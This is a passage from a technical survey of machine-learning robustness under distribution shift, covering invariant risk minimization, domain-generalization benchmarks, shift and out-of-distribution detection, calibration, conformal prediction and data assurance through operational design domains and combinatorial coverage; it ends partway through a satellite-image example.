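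The theory is also less favourable to IRM than this experiment suggests. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of features that vary with the environment. The coloured digits meet this condition, with two training environments and one such feature, colour. Scanners and patients can differ between hospitals in many more ways than there are hospitals in a dataset, so medical data may not meet it. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only the unreliable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

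For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. When conditions differ enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that IRMv1 can fail to find the invariance even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method. It can then do worse than ordinary training, and a limited sample makes the problem worse. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) found that IRMv1 works better when the spurious correlation varies more between training environments. The method is therefore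 most promising for developers who already have data from very different environments.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for keeping accuracy in new domains, but they had often tested them with different data, networks and tuning. In their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight of these methods under equal conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method. With three repetitions of the whole study, they had to train 45,900 networks.

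The table shows average accuracy in the hidden domains for six of the nine methods. The columns differ in the data used to choose among the 20 combinations of settings.

| Method | Held-out cases from the training domains | Each training domain left out in turn | Labelled cases from the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
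| MMD (also matches features) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was because they used a larger network, altered the training images in more varied ways and tuned carefully. They do not claim the other methods can never help. In six of the seven datasets, a new domain mainly changed how the pictures looked rather than which answer was right, so most of the comparison did not test the situation IRM was designed for.

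### Choosing among models without deployment data

The coloured digits did test that situation, and the way the settings were chosen affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each of the three environments in turn and averaged the scores. When they chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used labelled cases from the hidden environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%.

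A developer has to choose λ, the learning rate and other settings, and would normally keep the model with the best score on held-out data. When the reversed environment is the hidden one, a model that relies on colour scores about 85% on held-out training data, while a model that relies on shape scores at most 75%. The developer therefore discards the models that IRM was meant to find. Leaving out one training domain at a time does not help either, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

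The usual choice works well where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, as Miller and colleagues found for many shifts. But a developer needs labelled deployment cases to check whether they do. In the digits example, 20 such cases would usually be enough to choose between the models, since the colour model would get about two right and the shape model about 15. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. If two models disagree on 20% of cases, a developer needs about 8,000 labelled cases to measure the difference between their accuracies to within one percentage point, and could also use those cases for training.

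### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly confirm the DomainBed result. *PAPT++* (2026) reports an average of 68.9% for ordinary training over five levels of shift, and between 68.6% and 68.8% for DANN, CORAL, MMD and Group DRO.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal, which fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The gains were larger on other tasks, and at recognising actions in new kitchens the best method was four to six points ahead of ordinary training. At diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%, but a network trained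 on those conditions scored 99.9%. The best method also differed between tasks, so a developer with a new task could not have known in advance which one to use. MBCD had the highest average in the kitchens with video and sound, but came last on motor faults, slightly behind ordinary training.

There are also theoretical exceptions, such as the setting in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), where pooling the data is provably suboptimal and training that uses domain information does strictly better. Papers on new methods also continue to report gains. For example, *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than leading methods on WILDS's tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Given DomainBed's history, such gains are more convincing once someone else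 has reproduced them while tuning all the methods equally.

### Broad pretraining and careful fine-tuning

Larger improvements have come from networks that first learn from very broad data. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions, typically using at least 400 million pairs from the web. It does well on drawings and paintings, which had been difficult for networks trained on photographs.

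In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested why broad training data improves accuracy in new conditions. They built a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images in a web dataset, then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs. The CLIP model scored 17.8% on drawings and similar images. When they replaced 16 million of the photographs with such images, the score rose to 42.1%, while accuracy on photographs fell by only about one point. Broad data therefore helped mostly because it included examples of the new conditions. Some learning from photographs did carry over, since networks trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy.

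Further training on a narrower task can destroy some of this benefit. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one CLIP network in different ways on five of the DomainBed datasets. They split the test images by how closely the original network had matched each image to its correct label, which they treat as a measure of how well it had learned that image.

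| Method | All images | Well learned in pretraining | Poorly learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging parameters during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that included the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the network six points worse in new domains. CLIPood, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned networks and limits changes in the outputs, made it almost seven points better. This lead of nearly 13 points may come partly from a weak baseline, because the researchers used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning all of them equally. *ERM++* (2023), an improved version of ordinary training, reports a 15% gain over the standard version on networks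 of the same general type. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also concludes that combining several models often helps substantially, whereas many methods designed for new domains do not consistently beat ordinary training.

The poorly learned images were harder for every method, but difficulty does not explain the whole drop, because CLIPood's gap behind the network trained on the test domain grew from 6 points on well-learned images to 19 points on poorly learned ones. The clearest failure was on photographs from new wildlife cameras, where CLIPood scored 58.5% and the network trained on those cameras scored 92.4%.

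### Retraining only the last layer

A network may learn the core feature and still base its answers on the spurious one. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test pictures with plain grey, one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained only on pictures where the background matched the type of bird went from 38.4% to 94%.

They therefore kept the layers that compute features and retrained only the last one, which combines the features into an answer. Retraining needs a small labelled set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and takes minutes on a single processor even for large networks. They found that this method matched or beat the leading methods on standard benchmarks.

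Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining did not help when the extra data were as unbalanced as the original training data. If it had helped, as some studies had suggested, there would be no need to know the groups. They found that most of the benefit came from better balance, and that methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. This repair therefore works only if someone already suspects the shortcut or has a good stand-in for it.

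Retraining the last layer also cannot use a core feature that the network never learned. In tests like Shah and colleagues' digit task, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the core feature, but not reliably when the spurious feature was both perfectly predictive and much simpler. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical images, retraining could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations. This fits the layer-by-layer comparison described earlier, which found that shortcut learning is spread through many layers.

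### Adapting during use

A system can also adjust itself to unlabelled cases after deployment. One method in Eastwood's thesis *Shift happens* prepares for a new measuring device, such as a different X-ray scanner. The developer stores summary statistics of the training data and later adjusts the network until the new data have the same statistics. Eastwood reports better accuracy than earlier methods, with less data.

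This works if only the device has changed. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, restoring the old average brightness removes the problem. But if the images are brighter because more patients have fluid in their lungs, the same correction removes signs of disease.

Another of Eastwood's methods uses reliable features to work out how to use unreliable ones in a new place. In the cow and camel example, suppose the developer knows that shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. In the new region, shape and background point to the same animal in 30% of pictures, which the system can count without labels. If b is the share of pictures in which the background is right, and the two clues err independently for a given animal, then

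0.75b + 0.25(1 − b) = 0.30

so b = 0.10. The system can therefore reverse the background clue and reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone.

The calculation depends on the reliable feature staying reliable. Suppose the new region's pictures are also more blurred, so shape is right only 60% of the time. The two clues then agree in 42% of pictures, and the same equation gives b = 0.34 instead of 0.10. The system would trust shape over the reversed background and be right 60% of the time, when 90% was possible. Without labels, it could not detect the mistake from these two clues.

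## Detecting that conditions have changed after deployment

A deployed model can get worse without anyone noticing, whether it adapts to unlabelled cases or stays the same while conditions change. People monitor models to catch this, but monitoring involves three tasks that are easy to confuse: detecting that the inputs as a whole have changed, flagging a single unfamiliar input, and estimating whether accuracy has fallen when the correct answers are missing or late. A tool that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

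### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares old inputs with new ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. Suppose that 20,000 of the clinic's 100,000 past patients had a cough, compared with 20,500 of 100,000 recent ones. If nothing had changed, the best estimate for each group would be 20,250 patients with a cough and 79,750 without. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four counts:

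X² = 2 × 250²/20,250 + 2 × 250²/79,750 = 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about 0.5% of the time, so the mix of patients has probably changed. But if a cough still means a 40% chance of pneumonia, the error rate of the rule "never pneumonia" has risen only from 10% to 10.2%. With the same percentages and 1,000 patients in each group, X² would be 0.08 and the test would not detect the change.

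The test can also miss a serious problem. It would not detect that the definition of pneumonia had widened, because the share of patients with a cough stayed the same.

Images contain thousands of values, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of compressing them before testing for shift. For each remaining value, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To limit false alarms, they reported a shift from K tests only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/K. The best compression was the output probabilities of a classifier trained for the original task. Tests on these probabilities detected 51% of the simulated shifts with 200 images and 79% with 10,000.

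Some of the shifts the researchers found were harmless. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, although the two sets are supposed to be alike. A statistical test comparing the sixes in the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With another dataset, the researchers trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects from the other side. They detected the shift easily, but the classifier was just as accurate.

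To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. Someone then labels the images that this network most confidently identifies as new, and checks the deployed model on those. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but these images are the most unusual, so the model may do better on the rest.

### Flagging a single unfamiliar input

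Two-sample tests need many cases, so they can't warn a doctor about one patient's X-ray. Detectors for single inputs usually reuse the deployed classifier in one of two ways:

- **A confidence score** is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any answer. The detector flags inputs with a low score.
- **A distance score** compares the network's internal features for an input with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how far the features are from the average of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread. With a single feature e, it is ((e − μ)/σ)², where μ is the class average and σ the standard deviation.

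Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure what users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a large distance means the input has unusual features.

Photographs with several objects are hard to label but normal in ImageNet, and confidence-based scores separated them from foreign images with an AUC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about a foreign image. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones.

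Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that set the foreign images apart. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUC of 0.537.

False alarms are also a problem when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector flags 40% of foreign inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

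One proposed remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images. In Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, this improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. This conflict between detection and accuracy matters to a hospital with a new scanner, which usually wants its model to keep working on the new images rather than reject them all. Despite the criticism of confidence scores, a low score may still be a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

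### Networks trained on a single domain

Detection can be especially poor when all the training data come from one domain. A network that learns to classify colon tissue has no reason to record that an image shows tissue, because every training image does. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that an input x consists of features that determine its class and independent features, x_d, that identify its domain. They also assume that training finds the internal representation z that minimises

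I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I is the amount of information that two variables share, y is the correct answer and β is a constant. Storing anything about x_d increases the first term and does not help to predict y in the training data. The best representation therefore contains no information about the domain, so I(x_d; z) = 0.

The theorem describes an ideal case, because real networks do not compress their inputs so completely. The researchers tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, food and tissue slides. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted across 10 of these datasets, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

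| Method | New classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| The same distance, using a general pretrained network | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| General network as a filter, then distance to the nearest training images | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The general network had been trained on many kinds of images, so it easily detected images from other domains. It was worse at detecting new classes within a domain. Filtering images with the general network before passing them to the specialised one combined most of the strengths of both. On the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, the filtered method still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains, because a few odd training images had made the filter too loose.

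The claim that single-domain networks discard the information they need is too strong for real networks. With a network trained on colon tissue, the confidence score accepted 53% of images from other domains, including 38% of handwritten digits, but the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 12.5% using the same network. The network must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the domain. Software can also catch some foreign inputs without statistics by checking basic facts, such as the type of scan, against the operational design domain, which is the written specification of the conditions the system should work in.

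### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure how often the model is now wrong. Comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers can measure this, but the answers often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) notes that a company may learn about a fraud only from a later chargeback, and a lender may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults.

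In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled deployment data. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases. The developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on exactly 900 of those 1,000 cases, say 0.7. If the model exceeds 0.7 on only 780 of 1,000 deployment cases, its estimated accuracy is 78%. On most of the image and text datasets tested, the estimates were off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. When the deployment images showed new subtypes of the training classes, the best version of the method was off by an average of about 7 to 18 points.

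Every method of this kind fails under concept shift, as reweighting did in the clinic. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs are not enough to determine a model's accuracy in deployment without a further assumption that determines the right answers there.

Newer tools are more accurate within this limit. MOVAL, which Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusts confidence separately for each class, because networks are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In real-world classification tasks, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. It mainly addresses changes in how images are acquired, which usually don't change the correct answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*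 (2026) also uses the outputs of a general-purpose model, because a shift can amplify the biases in the deployed model's outputs.

The estimate also depends on whether the world has changed or only the recorded data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. If recorded activity falls, users may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a software fault may have failed to match some users with their listening history and recorded their activity as zero.

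The researchers simulated both problems and tried two estimators. Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's label. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
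|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the users had changed and the software also had faults, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method. Leest and colleagues therefore use the software's logs to find faults, then reproduce both the faults and any change in the users in old labelled data. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

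### When confidence stops matching accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of calibration under shift. It found that calibration gets worse even where accuracy partly holds up, according to the summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Accuracy is also a poor guide to which model is best calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, reports that cutting the training data from 75% to 1% left the ranking by accuracy fairly stable (a rank correlation of 0.75) but not the ranking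 by calibration (0.28).

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, a score difference of 3 gives 95% confidence, and T = 2 reduces this to 82%. The developer chooses T using held-out data from the training domain, so it may be wrong in other domains.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three recent image network designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On the second ImageNet test set, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The improvement was partly a coincidence, because the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy and so offset the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence in advance can therefore make calibration worse after a shift. On the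 most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised one recent network's calibration error by 0.034.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners and regions. Fine-tuning broadly pretrained networks and averaging the predictions of several gave the best calibration. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on in-distribution data.

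### Prediction intervals that allow for a shift

A model that predicts a number can report an interval. Conformal prediction builds one for any model from its past errors. With 99 held-out cases, for example, the interval could be the prediction plus or minus q, where q is the size of the 90th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the probability that it is no larger than q is at least 90%.

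Under covariate shift, the old errors no longer represent the new cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with the same weights w(x) as importance weighting. For a new input x, the share of old case i is

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The method adds up these shares, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 90%, and q is the error at that point. It assigns the new case's own share to an infinitely large error, because the case's true error is not yet known.

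The guarantee requires that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, that every kind of deployment input could also occur in the old data, and that the developer knows the weights. In an example using noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised the latter figure to 90.8%.

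Developers usually have to estimate the weights. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that coverage then falls by at most the average error in the weights, so an average error of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of old cases. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that if the weights have no upper limit, intervals from an unlucky set can have very low coverage even with the true weights.

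If the new case's share is above 10%, no finite error brings the total to 90%, so the interval is infinite and rules out no values. With 99 old cases of weight 1, this happens whenever the new case's weight is above 11.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for making 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. Without a shift, intervals from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. They then tested harder conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a new type of engine fault. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Weighted conformal prediction kept coverage near 95% where it gave an interval, but it gave none for 85% of cases.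 On the concrete data, the intervals it did give contained the true value only 67% of the time.

### Predicting failures from internal geometry

Some failures may be predictable before deployment. Chou and colleagues' geometric measures, which include the number of dimensions along which a network's representation of each class varies, need only in-distribution data. For 14 of 20 published network designs, the measures clearly favoured either the older or the newer version. When Chou and colleagues tested those versions' features on nine new datasets, the version with the richer geometry did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing by in-distribution accuracy was right only 37% of the time. For the largest transformer, however, choosing by geometry was right on only one of the nine datasets.

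These predictions concern new classes, for which the researchers trained a new final layer. When they corrupted the original images but kept the same classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The measures may therefore help a developer choose a network to adapt to a new task, but they are not a general warning of failure in deployment.

### Retraining, late labels and feedback

The usual response when a model becomes less accurate is to retrain it on recent data, but this would be a mistake if the cause were a fault like the one at the streaming service. A model retrained on the false zeros would learn that inactive users seldom cancel, and would be wrong again once engineers fixed the fault.

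Late labels slow retraining. If loans can take a year to default, a lender that waits for complete labels has to train on loans at least a year old. A lender that uses newer loans can underestimate the default rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 loans will default, spread evenly over the year. After three months only 25 have defaulted, and a model trained with the rest labelled as repaid learns a default rate of 2.5% instead of 10%.

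If experts can supply the answers quickly, the developer can have them label a small random sample of recent cases. For a model that is about 90% accurate, 400 labelled cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points. This method also works under concept shift.

A model's decisions can also change the data it learns from later. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses "feedback covariate shift", in which later inputs depend on the data used for training. Researchers had already adapted weighted conformal prediction to one round of this feedback, and the paper extends the analysis to several rounds.

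Decisions based on a model can also limit which outcomes are observed. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if a group it usually rejects becomes more likely to repay, the lender's data will not show the change. To detect such changes, it could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

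The problem is harder in hospitals, where treating flagged patients changes the outcomes used to retrain the model. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients flagged by a sepsis model would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that treatment prevents 20 of these cases. The records then show sepsis in only 20% of flagged patients, and a model retrained on them would estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, these patients would no longer get early treatment, and their rate of sepsis would return to 40%. Doctors cannot ethically withhold treatment at random to measure the true risk, so the hospital has to record which patients staff treated because of an alert and estimate what would have happened to them without the alert.

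## Data assurance: showing that the data represent the conditions of use

Monitoring finds a problem only after people have started to rely on a model. Developers can find some problems earlier by comparing their data with the conditions in which the model will be used. Data assurance is evidence that the data used to train and test a model are accurate and represent the deployment environment. It is one of the two main parts of AI assurance, along with evidence about the trained model. The startup with the blood test could have caught its mistake before training a model, because a table of ages would have shown how much the patients and the healthy donors differed.

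### From the conditions of use to a list of gaps

Comparing the data with the conditions of use requires a written specification of those conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from driving automation, where the engineering standards body SAE defines it to include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent (quoted in Rabe, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*). A specification for a chest X-ray model could list scanner types, hospital wards and patient ages.

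Rabe proposes five steps from the specification to the dataset:

1. Describe the conditions in ordinary language.
2. Split the description into dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. Combine the dimensions into a formal list of scenarios, leaving out those that make no sense.
4. Check which scenarios the existing data contain.
5. Remove cases that no scenario needs, and collect new ones where there are too few.

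Suppose a specification has four road types, five kinds of weather, three levels of light, and roadworks either present or absent. That makes 120 scenarios, or 100 if 20 are impossible. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent test cases from one scenario, its true error rate there is very probably below 1%. A developer who wants that much evidence for all 100 possible scenarios needs 30,000 test cases, and adding another dimension with four values could raise the number to 120,000. Rabe's method is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and when the plan appeared in 2026, Rabe had not yet run the planned tests on standard driving datasets.

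Some gaps will remain, so the developer has to record them and decide what to do about each one. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, suggest collecting or synthesising the missing data, switching to a model with better coverage, or alerting a person when the system enters a gap. The developer can also narrow the specification. If the data contain no freeway closures, for example, the operator of a driverless car could keep it away from closures until the data include some.

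### Four properties of a good dataset

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021), a survey of evidence for safety-critical uses, lists four properties that a dataset should have.

| Property | What it means | A dataset that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the task in the intended setting | Only German road signs, for a car that will drive in the UK |
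| Complete | The data include suitable distributions and combinations of features across the conditions of use | Photographs in which the background goes with the type of animal |
| Balanced | Classes and other features are not badly under-represented within the dataset | Almost only people aged 20 to 40, for a model meant for all ages |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are right | Street scenes in which some labellers call a person astride a bicycle a pedestrian and others a cyclist |

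Data can also be irrelevant because they contain too much information. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers with distinctive values for people already diagnosed. A model can score well by using these identifiers, but they won't help with a new patient. The surgical ink in the skin cancer images caused the same problem.

To be complete, the data must cover more than ordinary conditions. A camera may have a fly on its lens, which is part of the environment, or a cracked lens, which is a fault in the system. An attacker may also alter what the camera sees. Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness as an open problem, both for the intended conditions and for attacks.

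Balancing the data can conflict with matching the conditions of use. At the clinic, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a patient with a cough has a 40% chance of it. If the developer balances the data so that half the cases have pneumonia, that chance rises to 86% in the balanced data. The model has more examples of the disease to learn from, but the developer then has to correct its probabilities for the label shift that balancing created.

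### Matching the proportions

Even if a dataset contains every scenario, the proportions may be wrong. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises completeness checks because they confirm that each kind of object is in the data but not that it occurs as often as it should.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to check proportions in the data and apply it to software that helps aircraft avoid each other. The developer first needs a target distribution for each parameter. The best source is real-world data, followed in order by representative simulations, a physically reasonable assumption and expert knowledge. If none of these is available, the developer flags the parameter for investigation.

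The next step is to compare the data with the target. Stefani and colleagues found the chi-squared test unsuitable for large datasets, where it flags differences too small to matter, like the clinic's half-point rise in coughs. They therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q(x) is how often a condition x occurs in the conditions of use and P(x) is how often it occurs in the data, the divergence is

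D = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x))

D is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.00008 if 20.5% of patients in the data have a cough when the target is 20%. If 20% of patients in the clinic's data have a cough but 60% of its new patients do, D is 0.38. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.3 to 0.5 as poor and above 0.5 as a failure. These are their own rules of thumb, and no regulator has set them as limits.

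Data can get a good score even when they completely lack one of the conditions of use. For a missing condition, P(x) is 0 and D would be infinite, so the researchers replace the zero with one in a million. Suppose fog makes up 1% of the conditions of use, the data contain no fog, and all other conditions are in proportion. D is then only 0.08, which counts as "good" on their scale.

The method also checks one parameter at a time. In the cow and camel example, half the pictures show cows and half show grass, in both training and deployment. D is therefore 0 for the animal and 0 for the background, although the relation between them has reversed. D is 1.76 for the four combinations of animal and background. Checking combinations requires much more information, because the developer has to know how often each one occurs in use.

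### Counting combinations

A simpler check is whether each combination of conditions occurs in the data at all. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, gives the example of a car whose camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A dataset could contain many white trucks and many bright skies without showing the two together.

The method comes from ordinary software testing. As Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, note, interactions between two, three or four components account for most software faults, so testers can find most faults without trying every possible input. For combinations of t features, the combinatorial coverage of a dataset is

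number of t-way combinations of values in the data ÷ number of possible t-way combinations

Kuhn illustrates this with four binary variables (a, b, c and d) and the four cases 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Each pair of variables can take four combinations of values.

| Pair | Combinations in the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 00, 01, 10 | 0.75 |
| a, c | 00, 01, 10 | 0.75 |
| a, d | 00, 01, 11 | 0.75 |
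| b, c | 00, 11 | 0.50 |
| b, d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1.00 |
| c, d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1.00 |

The six pairs have 24 possible combinations, and the data contain 19 of them, so the two-way coverage is 19/24, or 0.79. Adding the cases 1100 and 1010 would supply the other five. Six of the 16 possible cases would then cover every pair of values. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this kind of small test set, called a covering array, as a way to avoid testing every combination of conditions.

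A dataset can cover every two-way combination of values and still miss many larger combinations. For example, six cases can cover every two-way combination of four binary variables. But these variables have 32 possible three-way combinations, and each case contains only four of them, so six cases contain at most 24 and miss at least a quarter.

Many possible combinations may never occur in use, so low coverage of all of them need not matter. In 2021, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that compares two datasets instead. If S is the training data, T is data from the deployment environment, and Sₜ and Tₜ are the t-way combinations in each, the set difference coverage is

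|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

This measure is the share of combinations in the deployment data that never occur in the training data. A value of 0 means the training data contain all of these combinations, and 1 means they contain none. Swapping the two datasets usually gives a different result.

### Aircraft in California

The standard example is the task of detecting aircraft in 32,000 small satellite images of California, a quarter of which show one. A network trained on images from Southern California lost accuracy on images from Northern California, but one trained on Northern images did not lose accuracy on Southern ones, even though the Northern dataset is only about half as large.

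*ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes how the researchers compared the datasets. The images came with no information except their location, so the researchers calculated 12 features from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They split each feature into three ranges and paired each range with each label, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations.

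| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Combinations present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
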